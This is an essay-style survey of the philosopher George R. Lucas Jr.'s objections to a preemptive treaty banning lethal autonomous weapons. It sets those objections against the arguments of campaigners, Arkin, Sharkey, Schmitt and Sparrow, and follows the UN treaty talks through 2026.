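# George R. Lucas Jr. on banning lethal autonomous weapons

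## The calls for a ban and who made them

George R. Lucas Jr. is an American philosopher of military ethics who opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Between 2009 and 2013, a small group of scholars, and then a coalition of human rights and disarmament organisations, urged governments to adopt a preemptive ban, a treaty outlawing such weapons before armed forces had widely built or used them. Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, called such proposals premature and instead offered eleven "precepts", or rules of good practice.

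Lucas began in physics and took a doctorate in philosophy at Northwestern University in 1978, according to Jacob Sandstrom's profile in *The Key Reporter*. When the 2013 essay appeared, he was a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School in California and held a chair in ethics at the US Naval Academy. He later taught at the Naval War College, according to Penn Law's biographical note *George R. Lucas, Jr* (2019). His book *Anthropologists in Arms* (2009) dealt with the ethics of military anthropology, and he returned to the subject of new weapons in *Law, Ethics and Emerging Military Technologies* (2023). Lucas and the roboticist Ronald Arkin, one of the main figures in the dispute, were two of eleven co-authors on Marchant, Allenby and colleagues' law review article *International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011).

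### Which weapons, and which law

Remote crews flew the armed drones that the United States used over Afghanistan and Pakistan in those years, picking targets on a screen and firing. An autonomous weapon has no crew controlling it at the moment of attack, though people still build, program and deploy it.

Taken literally, the definition covers automatic defences such as the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships. The Phalanx can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile without anyone pressing a trigger, because sailors would have only seconds to react. Campaigners have mostly treated such guns as a separate case, since they fire at a narrow class of fast-moving objects while a crew watches and can switch them off.

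The Israeli Harpy comes closer to the definition. The Sheffield roboticist Noel Sharkey (2012) writes in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that the Harpy loiters in the air until it detects a radar signal, checks its database to see whether the radar is friendly, and dives onto it if not. Nobody approves the individual target. Sharkey objects that the Harpy cannot tell a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. So at least one weapon that fits the definition was already in service when the campaigners spoke of acting in advance. They worried most about future machines that would pick out people.

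Their legal case rests on the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its principle of distinction requires armed forces to attack only combatants and military objects. An artillery officer may shell an ammunition depot but not a row of houses to frighten the families inside. When the target is lawful, the principle of proportionality still forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage. This principle permits some civilian deaths but gives no formula for how many. Killing a dozen shoppers to destroy one parked supply truck would violate it, but the same number of deaths might not if the target were the headquarters directing a major offensive.

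### Three calls for a prohibition

In September 2009 Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Peter Asaro, who had been reading one another's papers, founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) recall in *Armed military robots* that autonomous weapons had appeared in the planning roadmaps of all the US forces since the early 2000s, but that states had not discussed them with each other.

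At first ICRAC's founders called only for talks on arms control for military robots. Their *Mission Statement* (2009) proposed that these talks consider prohibiting the development, deployment and use of armed autonomous systems.

The demand grew stronger a year later, at a workshop the Robot Arms Control Committee held in Berlin. A majority of participants endorsed a statement, signed by 21 people, that called for a ban on the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of armed autonomous robot weapons. Remotely piloted machines would face only limits on such things as range, payload, endurance and numbers. The statement allowed exceptions where automation "has long been customary", or where there was a compelling case that it was necessary to protect human life from immediate threats. A gun like the Phalanx would presumably qualify on either ground. The signatories left the exact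 definitions to the negotiators of a future treaty. Other participants disagreed with the wording, or with the ethics and political strategy behind it.

Human Rights Watch, which had helped to win the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, approached the Committee in February 2012. On 19 November 2012 it published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. Human Rights Watch (2012) asked governments to ban in advance, by treaty, the development, production and use of any weapon able to "choose and fire on targets without human intervention". For research, it proposed only a professional code of conduct for roboticists.

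When the report came out, the political scientist Charli Carpenter called this a watershed on the blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter's studies of weapons campaigns had suggested that a campaign's prominence depends most on whether Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross take part.

Seven organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Robot Arms Control Committee, agreed in New York on 19 October 2012 to form the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The Campaign went public in London on 23 April 2013 with *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), which called for a treaty and national laws against the development, production and use of these weapons. It urged haste because changing course would be difficult once states had invested in the weapons and written them into military doctrine. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium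 rather than a ban in a report to the Human Rights Council that spring. He wanted each state to suspend testing, production and use until states had agreed on a framework.

What each group wanted to prohibit differs in ways that matter for judging Lucas's reply.

| Text | Research | Development | Production or acquisition | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's founding statement, 2009 (for discussion) | no | yes | no | yes |
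| Berlin statement, 2010 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| *Losing Humanity*, 2012 | code of conduct only | yes | yes | yes |
| Campaign launch, 2013 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Lucas describes the proposals as outlawing "research, development, design, and manufacturing". By including research, he somewhat overstates what the groups had asked for up to the Campaign's launch in 2013. The Committee added research soon afterwards. Sharkey (2014), in *ICRAC celebrates successful fulfillment of its 2009 mission*, announced that it would now work for a legal instrument prohibiting "research, development and production". A ban on development would also cover some applied research in practice, since no clear line divides the two.

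The demand has since become more detailed and, in one respect, narrower. In a 2024 submission to the UN secretary-general, Human Rights Watch asked for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and those that inherently lack "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase for human judgment in each use of force. The treaty would regulate other autonomous weapons but not ban them.

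### The argument of *Losing Humanity*

The report's case for a ban runs through five premises.

1. Distinction requires a soldier to read people. Fighters mix with civilians, and telling them apart depends on subtle cues to what a person intends, which a machine cannot interpret.
2. Proportionality requires human judgment, case by case, in situations that change quickly. Programmers cannot settle those judgments in advance.
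3. Machines have no compassion. Fellow feeling sometimes stops a soldier from killing, and it protects civilians even where legal rules fail.
4. Courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for a machine's unlawful killings, so the law would lose some of its power to deter them.
5. The Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of the law of armed conflict, calls for respect for the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent. Many people find killing by machine repugnant.

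From these Human Rights Watch concluded that no technical improvement would make the weapons acceptable, and that states should prohibit them before they spread.

The report illustrates the first premise with a frightened mother who runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier can recognise that she is afraid and that the children are playing. A fully autonomous weapon might register one person running towards it and two who are armed.

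That is a good example of a case that is difficult for a machine, though not necessarily impossible. A reader named Mark, who favoured a ban, raised this doubt early on in a comment under Carpenter's post on Duck of Minerva. He objected that the report was full of unsupported assertions about what machines cannot do, and asked how much understanding of intentions the law requires and how much soldiers typically have. He also pointed out that the law forbids excessive civilian harm but does not require the least possible harm. If autonomous weapons brought a large military advantage and little added risk to civilians, a case based on civilian protection would support restricting their use, not prohibiting them. Mark expected that case to lead to codes of ethics and cautious deployment, and he thought a human right not to be killed on the decision of a machine was a better basis for a ban.

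Carpenter answered that campaigners tend to pick the argument most likely to move their audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate ties it to humanitarian law and the protection of civilians. That explains why campaigners chose these arguments, but it does not fix the premises. The claims about distinction and proportionality are forecasts about engineering, which can justify caution for a long time but cannot justify saying "never". The appeals to compassion and public conscience do not depend on forecasts, but they have a different weakness. Some emotions restrain soldiers, but others, such as fear and the wish for revenge, which are Arkin's starting point, lead soldiers to kill people they should spare.

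### Arkin's hope and Sharkey's reply

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, was working on robots for the US Army and was troubled by a report from the Surgeon General's Office on the battlefield ethics of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. He became convinced that autonomous robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of". Arkin argues that a robot feels no rage at the death of a comrade, and that because it has no life of its own to protect, its designers can have it hold fire in doubtful cases where a frightened soldier would shoot first.

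Arkin sketched software to go with the hope. An "ethical governor" would check every proposed attack against encoded laws of war and rules of engagement, the military's own orders on when its forces may use force, and would block any attack that failed. A second mechanism modelled guilt. The program keeps a single number, V_guilt, which rises each time someone reports an ethical violation, and it applies this rule:

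If V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ∅

Here Max_guilt is a fixed threshold and P_l-ethical is the set of lethal actions available to the robot. When guilt exceeds the threshold, that set becomes empty and the robot stops firing.

Sharkey compares Arkin's "guilt" function to a thermostat, which turns off the heat at a set temperature without feeling anything. He thinks "weapons disabler" would be an honest name for it, and that "guilt" misleads lawmakers into thinking a machine understands its responsibilities. His more damaging point is that the governor has no sensors and cannot tell a combatant from a civilian, so it depends entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet built. Arkin had designed a check on the decision to fire but left the perception and judgment behind that decision to future engineers. To reduce misconduct by soldiers, Sharkey would spend the money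 on better training and closer monitoring.

Sharkey's own case against machines is more detailed than the one in *Losing Humanity*. Cameras and heat sensors can establish little more than that something is a human being, and he notes that British teenagers defeat surveillance cameras by putting up their hoods. Programming is another obstacle, because a computer needs every step specified and the law has no definition of a civilian that anyone could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol to the Conventions defines a civilian only as a person who is not a combatant. Even a machine with perfect sensors would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness that soldiers use. Sharkey suspects that this last ability may be impossible to compute, though he grants in a footnote that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind.

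Sharkey divides proportionality into two problems. The easy problem is choosing the munition and aim that will do the least harm around a target already chosen. The US military had software for this, known as "bugsplat". If the target were near a school with 200 children, such software might mean that 50 died instead of all 200. The hard problem is deciding whether to strike at all, which requires weighing lives against a military gain and guessing whether the attack will turn the local population against the attacker. Sharkey wants an accountable commander to make that decision, and he ends by calling for a total global ban on developing autonomous lethal targeting.

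In 2012 Sharkey thought that limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, might arrive within fifty years. Machine vision and reasoning have advanced far faster than that, which weakens his doubts about sensors and common sense. The hard proportionality problem remains a stronger objection, because improved perception does not help anyone decide how many lives a bridge is worth. A defender of autonomous weapons could answer that the commander settles that question before launch and leaves the machine only the easy part. That answer works for a weapon that strikes within minutes, but less well for one that searches for hours while people move in and out of the area.

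Arkin and Sharkey both compare autonomous weapons with human soldiers. Arkin predicts that the weapons will do better, and Sharkey replies that nobody can count on them ever doing as well. The two debated each other at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014, during the first multilateral meeting on autonomous weapons, in which 87 countries took part.

Lucas had direct contact with both sides. He wrote an article with Arkin, and Sharkey thanks him, among others, for comments on drafts of a 2012 article, though this doesn't show that they agreed. In the 2013 essay, Lucas discusses what he calls the "Arkin-Sharkey debate" and attributes the proposals he rejects to the Robot Arms Control Committee and Human Rights Watch. He does not mention the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, although it launched in London six months before he visited the Committee's website in October 2013, the date given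 in a footnote. Both groups he names sat on the Campaign's steering committee, and the Campaign wanted the same treaty as Human Rights Watch, so his objections to that treaty also apply to the Campaign's demand.

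## Why Lucas called a ban premature and unenforceable

Lucas deals with the proposed ban in one paragraph and one long footnote. He calls such proposals "premature, ill timed, and ill informed" and "classic examples of poor governance". The passage runs together six objections that need separate answers:

1. A ban comes too early.
2. *Losing Humanity*, the Human Rights Watch report, is well meant but technically misinformed.
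3. A ban ignores the concerns of most of those it would affect.
4. Nobody could enforce it against states and armed groups that disregard international law.
5. A ban that nobody enforces weakens respect for law.
6. It would hold back useful robots, such as those for disaster relief.

Lucas gives most of these reasons a sentence or less, without a worked example. "Premature" and "unenforceable" also conflict. A premature ban may be right in ten years, once people know more about the weapons, but if nobody can enforce a ban, it is a bad idea in any year and there is no need to argue about timing. Lucas never says what would have to happen before a ban became timely, as anyone who relies on timing alone should.

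### Is it too early?

Lucas supports his claim that a ban is premature mostly indirectly. He thinks the debate has drifted into science fiction about machines with moral reasoning, when the practical task is to set a standard for engineers. He asks why we should not require engineers and the military to build machines that obey the law "and otherwise to desist until they succeed." Taken literally, this is close to the moratorium Christof Heyns proposed the same year, except that Lucas would let testing continue.

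Ronald Arkin put the timing objection more clearly two years later. Georgia Tech's *Ron Arkin Discusses Why a Ban on Warfighting Robots is Premature* (2015) reproduces a passage in which he wrote that he was "not averse to a ban" but wanted research to continue "for the time being", because he still hoped that such weapons would spare civilians. If the research disappointed him, a ban would still be possible. His argument supports research much more than it supports use, so a person could accept it and still want armies to keep the weapons out of combat.

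Although Lucas objected to a ban in 2013, he did not think it was too early to discuss rules. The 2011 article he wrote with Marchant and colleagues called for a national and international dialogue before anyone deployed lethal autonomous robots, and treaties were among the options it reviewed.

The campaigners' best reply to the objection that a ban is premature is that governments will not give the weapons up once they have invested in them, so the right moment may never come. This is a good reply on timing, but it supports early rules of any kind, not a total ban in particular.

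The objection that a ban is premature has also weakened. Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots, said in November 2026 that autonomous weapons technology "is being deployed on the battlefield". Løvold (2026), who openly supports a treaty, quotes her in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, an account written from Geneva. A government that wants to wait for evidence about how such weapons behave can now start collecting it.

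### Schmitt's case against *Losing Humanity*

Lucas complains that the report often describes technical matters incorrectly or incompletely, and he calls many of its observations "highly misleading". He does not identify any specific errors, so readers cannot check the charge.

Michael Schmitt, who headed the international law department at the US Naval War College, had already published a much more detailed attack on the report. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) argued that the report confuses whether the law forbids a weapon as such with whether it forbids a particular use of a lawful weapon. Biological weapons are unlawful even against soldiers, while a rifle is lawful even though a soldier can use it to murder a civilian. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could lawfully have fired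 them at troops in open desert.

Schmitt applies the same reasoning to autonomous weapons. A machine that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian could lawfully attack a tank formation in remote desert, or warships far from shipping routes, if its range or programming keeps it there. A machine designed to hunt fighters in a city would need to tell them from civilians, and if it could not, it would be illegal even without a new treaty.

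On proportionality, Schmitt concedes that machines were unlikely to judge the military value of a strike well in the near future, so he proposes that people do it beforehand. A commander would set a maximum level of civilian harm, X, for attacking a single tank. If X were two deaths, the machine would hold fire whenever it expected more than two. The starting value would have to be very cautious, and the software could raise it if it found a concentration of tanks, which is a more valuable target. Operators would also have to adjust X as the campaign changed. But adjusting X during a mission requires a working radio link, and Marchant and colleagues list the loss of such links among the main reasons for making weapons autonomous.

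Schmitt's strongest point concerns a legal rule, omitted from the report, that requires an attacker to choose, among the feasible means of getting the same military result, the one likely to do least harm to civilians. The rule forbids an army to send an autonomous weapon where a human-controlled one would do the job with less civilian harm and no serious added risk to its operators. But the autonomous weapon might sometimes be the less harmful choice, and then a ban would cause civilian deaths. Schmitt recalls that in 1988 the computers of the USS *Vincennes* correctly showed an Iranian airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack them and shot it down.

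All this seriously weakens the claim that autonomous weapons could never comply with the law. It weakens the case for a treaty less, because states can agree to give up weapons that are lawful today. An army could lawfully lay landmines in a fenced and marked field, yet many states renounced them after seeing what mines did to farmers and children. In 2012, Human Rights Watch could not point to similar experience with autonomous weapons. Schmitt stressed this, writing that no such weapon had "even left the drawing board". The Israeli Harpy already existed, so he overstated the point, but it was fair for machines that would hunt people.

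### Whose concerns count

Lucas's third objection, that the proposals are out of step with most of the "stakeholders" they would affect, has the least support. He doesn't say who these stakeholders are or cite a survey. If he means armed forces, manufacturers and robotics laboratories, he may well have been right. But weapons also affect the people who live where armies use them, and he says nothing about what those people want.

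Governments are a poor stand-in for those people, but their votes can at least be counted. In the UN General Assembly, 152 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023, and 166 voted for another a year later. The latest resolution received 163 votes in favour on 29 October 2026, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). These resolutions are not binding, and a vote for one is not a vote for the total ban that Lucas was attacking, but they make it hard to maintain that only a few activists are concerned about the weapons. However, every state has one vote in the Assembly, while an arms treaty depends far more on the states that have the arms.

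### Landmines and blinding lasers

Lucas writes that a ban would be "unacceptable to, and unenforceable against, many of the relevant parties". "Unacceptable" applies to states that would refuse to join, while "unenforceable" covers both states that would join and cheat and parties that are not states. The 2011 article is more careful on this point. It lists what an arms treaty can restrict (acquisition, research, testing, deployment, transfer and use) and warns that a treaty binds only states that consent to it, that members can withdraw, and that armed groups cannot join and may ignore it.

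The 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines has run into all three problems. Marchant and colleagues noted in 2011 that the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries were outside it. Russia has since laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in 2025 that they would leave. Armed groups still plant improvised mines. Yet the treaty shows that a ban can do a lot of good without binding the most dangerous armies, since its members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

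Blinding lasers are a more hopeful precedent for a ban. In 1995 states added a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 UN treaty under which they have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The protocol prohibits the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Chinese and American versions were close to service, but no army had fought with them on any scale, and none has since. The United States, Russia and China all joined the protocol. Schmitt is right that there is "little historical precedent for banning weaponry before it has been fielded", but the protocol shows that such a ban is possible.

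Armies lost almost nothing by giving up blinding lasers, since they had plenty of other ways to disable a soldier, but autonomy is much more useful to them. It keeps a weapon working when the enemy jams its radio, and it removes the delay of waiting for a person to decide. It is also harder to detect. An inspector can count mines in a warehouse, but two drones that look identical may differ only in whether the software waits for a human to approve the target, and a technician can change that in an update. A ban on autonomous weapons therefore seems harder to enforce than either precedent, which makes Lucas's objection stronger than his one sentence on it suggests.

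The objection that lawless states and groups would ignore a ban does not settle the matter, because they also break the law of armed conflict, which Lucas relies on to govern these weapons, and would ignore voluntary precepts too. The real worry must be that law-abiding states would disarm while their enemies did not. The right to withdraw from a treaty protects states against that risk, though it looks like a weakness. Finland could join the landmine treaty knowing that it could leave if the threat from Russia grew, and it later left.

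Lucas feared that breaches of a ban would weaken respect for law generally, but he gives no case in which this happened. Landmines offer some evidence each way. The five departing countries used the treaty's own exit procedure, which suggests that they took its obligations seriously enough to want release from them. But Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty in the middle of a war, which the treaty has no provision for. This is the kind of erosion Lucas feared, though it came from a member under invasion rather than a state with no regard for law.

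### Would a ban stop rescue robots?

Lucas says a ban on further development and use would probably impede autonomous robots for natural disasters and humanitarian crises, which Human Rights Watch never meant to prohibit. He does not explain how, but it is most likely because military and rescue robots share technology. A robot searching a collapsed building needs to move over rubble and recognise a human body, whether it is looking for survivors or enemies. If a treaty forbade research on those abilities because of their military use, rescue work would suffer.

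Human Rights Watch had not asked for a ban on research, however. Even a ban on development can allow civilian work if it defines the prohibited work by its purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bars states from developing chemical weapons but lets them make and study many of the same chemicals for industry and medicine. Lucas's objection has some force against a loosely worded ban on development, or against the ban on research that the Robot Arms Control Committee later sought.

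The objection has almost no force against a ban on use alone. Rescuing people after an earthquake doesn't require using an autonomous weapon. The blinding-laser protocol doesn't restrict research or production, and it expressly allows for other military lasers. A ban on use might still discourage some military funding that would have benefited rescue robots, but that effect is small and speculative.

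Campaigners can answer Lucas's objection about rescue robots by seeking only a ban on use, but that narrower ban would be harder to enforce. States could build and store autonomous weapons, then break the promise on the first day of a war. The less a treaty restricts research and development, the less it can do to stop such a sudden change of mind.

### The treaty effort to December 2026

By 2026 the main proposal in Geneva had shifted from banning all autonomous weapons to prohibiting some and regulating others. A group of governmental experts working under the Convention had spent three years drafting a text to do this. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered in Geneva on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty urged states to adopt that text as it stood or in a stronger form.

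Docherty singled out paragraph 36 of the draft, on human control and judgment. It calls for:

- a responsible chain of command, so that a person can assess whether an attack is legal
- limits on the type of target, the area, the duration, the scale and the number of attacks
- assurance that only a human can change the targets or the mission
- a way to deactivate or neutralise the weapon

Human Rights Watch still wanted to prohibit weapons that target people and to add references to human rights law, but Docherty said these changes could wait for negotiations.

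The Red Cross had recommended a similar mix of prohibitions and regulations in 2021. This structure solves a problem the campaign had from the start, which is that a total ban needs a definition that covers a robot hunting people but excludes the Phalanx gun on a warship. A mixed treaty can regulate the gun instead of banning it, so states that own such defences can sign. The change also brings campaigners closer to Schmitt than either side might have expected in 2013. He argued that a crude machine could be lawful if its operators confined it to an empty area for a limited time, and paragraph 36 would make similar limits a general requirement.

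The September session did not end as Human Rights Watch had hoped. Løvold calls the report the expert group adopted "heavily watered-down" and blames the United States and Russia. The decision on what to do next passed to the Convention's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November and ran into the following morning.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed negotiations in 2027 and 2028, with fifteen days of talks each year and a draft protocol at the end. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish in one year. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But the Convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision.

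Løvold's account of the last night shows how much that matters. On the Friday afternoon, the text was a proposal to negotiate a "framework protocol". Over the following hours this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and a presumption in favour of a protocol. The presumption was then dropped. Around two in the morning, states were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

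States therefore gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument, and postponed deciding whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, defended the result as a "significant step forward". The Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for binding rules.

Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States favours voluntary norms. Israel also opposed a timetable for binding rules, while France, Germany and Italy joined 47 other states in asking for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a second-hand summary of Guardian reporting. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. It defined them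 as weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, which is so narrow that the ban would cover few weapons that any army wants.

Lucas's prediction that many of the relevant parties would find a ban unacceptable has proved largely accurate. After twelve years of talks, two of the most heavily armed states have refused even to promise negotiations on a treaty milder than the one he criticised. He expected opposition "especially" from those with little regard for international law, but his own government has been one of the main obstacles. Schmitt's forecast was less accurate. He thought it unlikely that any state would seriously consider a ban until the weapons' potential was better understood, but dozens now want at least a partial one.

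The predictions about a ban's effects cannot be tested against the diplomatic record. No ban has existed, so no state has joined one and cheated, and no rescue laboratory has had to work under one. Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty will have to pursue it outside the Convention, as they did with landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would not need Russian or American consent, and would probably begin without either country as a member.

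## Accountability and whether machines need morality

Lucas thinks both sides of the moral debate about autonomous weapons are mistaken to start by asking whether machines can be moral, because nobody needs them to be. "We neither want nor need our unmanned systems to be ethical," Lucas writes. He says they should be safe and reliable, and their programming should conform to the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. He considers computer models of moral reasoning irrelevant and a long way off, though he doesn't claim they are impossible.

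Lucas wants weapons to be lawful in roughly the way that a lift protects its passengers without caring about them, by not moving while its doors are open. If engineers can build such weapons, Arkin's artificial guilt is unnecessary, and the lack of compassion that Human Rights Watch complained of in 2012 matters much less.

But the lift's makers could turn the safety rule into a switch, which is hard to do with much of the law of armed conflict. Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, argues that following laws is far more demanding for a machine than it looks. The rules are of many kinds, their terms vary in meaning, and applying them can require reasoning about the whole situation. Judgments of proportionality in particular are left to a commander's common sense and good faith. A machine may therefore need something close to moral judgment just to be lawful, which would make Lucas's requirement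 less modest than it seems.

### The marine sanctuary and the crowded town

Lucas, in *Automated warfare* (2014), gives an example in which the requirement really is modest. A crewed ship near the disputed Senkaku islands controls several robotic underwater vehicles, which keep watch on behalf of an ally such as Japan. Their orders are to search, find and report, then carry on or return. One of them finds a foreign submarine surveying the seabed for minerals. The submarine flees into a marine sanctuary run by another country, which the vehicle is not allowed to enter.

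A human captain in this position would have standing orders to "contact operational headquarters" for clearance or abandon the chase. Lucas says engineers could fairly easily program the vehicle to do the same, and he calls such a mission "highly scripted".

The script works because the sanctuary's boundary is defined by coordinates on a chart. The vehicle compares its position with those coordinates, requests clearance when it reaches the boundary, and turns back if none comes. It can do this without understanding why anyone protects the sanctuary. If it turns back unnecessarily, the navy loses track of a submarine, but nobody dies.

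These features limit what the example can prove. The vehicle attacks nothing, so it isn't an autonomous weapon, and someone at headquarters makes the only difficult decision. The vehicle may also be unable to ask headquarters. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, point out that communication through water is unreliable and that any signal can give away a submerged vehicle's position. If it can't ask, it can only turn back, which is a safe default for a scout but not for an armed vehicle defending a ship.

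In a crowded town, no line on a chart separates lawful targets from civilians. Whether an armed man there is a lawful target depends on what he is doing and why. Under Red Cross guidance, civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting, which means that their act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause it directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A shopkeeper firing at looters does not meet the last condition, although a camera would show a man with a rifle shooting at people. A machine programmed to stop and ask in every doubtful case would have to ask constantly. Sharkey's doubts about distinction apply to places like this, and the sanctuary example does not answer them.

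Lucas accepted as much in a talk at Santa Clara University in 2013. Green reports in *Robot Morality* (2013) that Lucas answered the question "Can a machine have a conscience?" with a definite no. He preferred to ask whether engineers could design a robot that complied with the laws of war and the demands of morality, and his answer to that was "maybe". He said armies would not use robots for ground fighting like that in Afghanistan, because robots could not handle it. Armies would start with easier work, such as reconnaissance or guarding zones that people may not enter. He said he did not want to give his robot vacuum cleaner a pistol, and also warned that strong artificial intelligence would probably be unpredictable.

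The weak step in this argument is the assumption that armies will not use robots for tasks the robots cannot handle. Lucas's limit is sensible, but something has to hold armies to it. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), a second report written with Harvard's clinic, cites cluster munitions as a warning. Their defenders used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, yet even generally responsible armies fired them widely into populated areas.

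By 2016 he had also softened the claim that lawful machines are enough. He and Sparrow, who describe their perspectives as "somewhat contrasting", wrote that "the law does not exhaust ethics" and that some lawful acts may be morally impermissible. They discuss sailors' duty to rescue people lost at sea, including enemies, when this does not endanger their own ship. The duty might be especially strict for a vessel without a crew, because stopping would risk no lives. But it may not apply at all if the designers gave the vessel no way to pick anyone up, so someone has to decide on moral grounds whether to include one.

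### Who answers for a killing

Robert Sparrow had raised the main accountability objection well before that collaboration, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned or misidentified the soldiers. Its software has perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the aircraft does it.

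The programmers deserve blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer of the risk, and a system that learns from experience will do things they didn't intend and couldn't predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer took a risk by launching the aircraft, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target, and Sparrow grants that holding the officer responsible is fair with existing weapons. If a machine truly chooses its own targets, though, the officer would be taking the blame for the machine's choice. Punishing the machine is no use unless it can suffer in a way people would recognise.

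Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, since otherwise "we treat our enemy like vermin". Using autonomous weapons would therefore wrong either the victims or the officer who took the blame. He likens the machines to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully and too immature to be responsible themselves.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, and they have no doubt that Kony and his adult lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, and that the same goes for giving one to a machine. This seems right, because an army that sends out an aircraft capable of deciding to massacre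 prisoners is already seriously at fault, even if the aircraft hasn't yet attacked anyone.

Human Rights Watch argues on legal grounds that a machine cannot be guilty of a crime, because a crime requires both a forbidden act and a guilty state of mind. A machine can perform the act but has no intentions, and international courts try only human beings. Whoever launched the machine is directly guilty only if they meant to commit a crime. This argument does not depend on machines having reasons of their own.

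The law can also punish commanders for crimes by their subordinates, under the doctrine of command responsibility. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to using it here:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, and a machine cannot.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had information alarming enough to require an inquiry.
- The commander must have failed to prevent or punish it, but nobody can punish a machine, and an attack may happen too fast to stop.
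- The commander must have had effective control, which a broken radio link could remove.

Suing for damages is hardly easier. In the United States, the armed forces are immune from suits over wartime combat and over acts in foreign countries. Contractors are generally immune too if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not mislead it.

Lucas replied, two years before *Mind the Gap*, that machines have no beliefs, intentions or desires, so by definition they cannot commit war crimes, though the people around them can. He says the law already applies to individuals and organisations that are reckless or criminally negligent in designing, making or using unmanned systems, citing the 2011 article he wrote with Marchant and colleagues.

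This argument works well against Sparrow's aircraft example. If the machine makes no real choice, the result comes directly from the programmers' work, and investigators can look for fault among people as they would after a plane crash. The argument works less well against Human Rights Watch, which agrees that a machine cannot commit a crime and argues that command responsibility fails for that reason. Lucas also doesn't discuss immunity from lawsuits. However, the immunity that would protect the maker of an autonomous drone also protects the maker of an ordinary bomb, so it is a reason to change American law whether or not autonomous weapons are banned.

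### An error without negligence

Suppose an army tests an anti-tank drone for years and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than human gunners. A commander sends it after tanks in farmland that scouts have just reported clear of civilians. A farmer then drives in on a tractor, towing a long steel pipe. Low sun on the wet metal produces an image that nobody had tested the drone on or had reason to, and the drone classifies the tractor as a tank and kills the farmer.

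Nobody intended this, so there was no war crime. Nobody was reckless or negligent either, so no one is liable under the law Lucas relies on. The state can pay the family, and Human Rights Watch concedes that holding the state responsible is relatively easy. Lucas's own precepts would also provide for compensation. Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault is not accountability, because it neither punishes nor deters.

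In this case, however, nobody deserves punishment. A human gunner who made an equally reasonable mistake would not go to prison. Simpson and Müller compare such deaths to those caused when a properly built bridge collapses in a flood expected once in 300 years. Engineers could have made the bridge stronger, but the money would have done more good elsewhere, and the deaths are nobody's fault. They also discuss an anti-malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. Whether the drug is acceptable depends on how common hallucinations are among everyone who takes it and on how much protection it gives, so one patient's hallucinations cannot settle the question. Simpson and Müller conclude that governments must set and enforce a standard of reliability, and that the risks must be fairly distributed.

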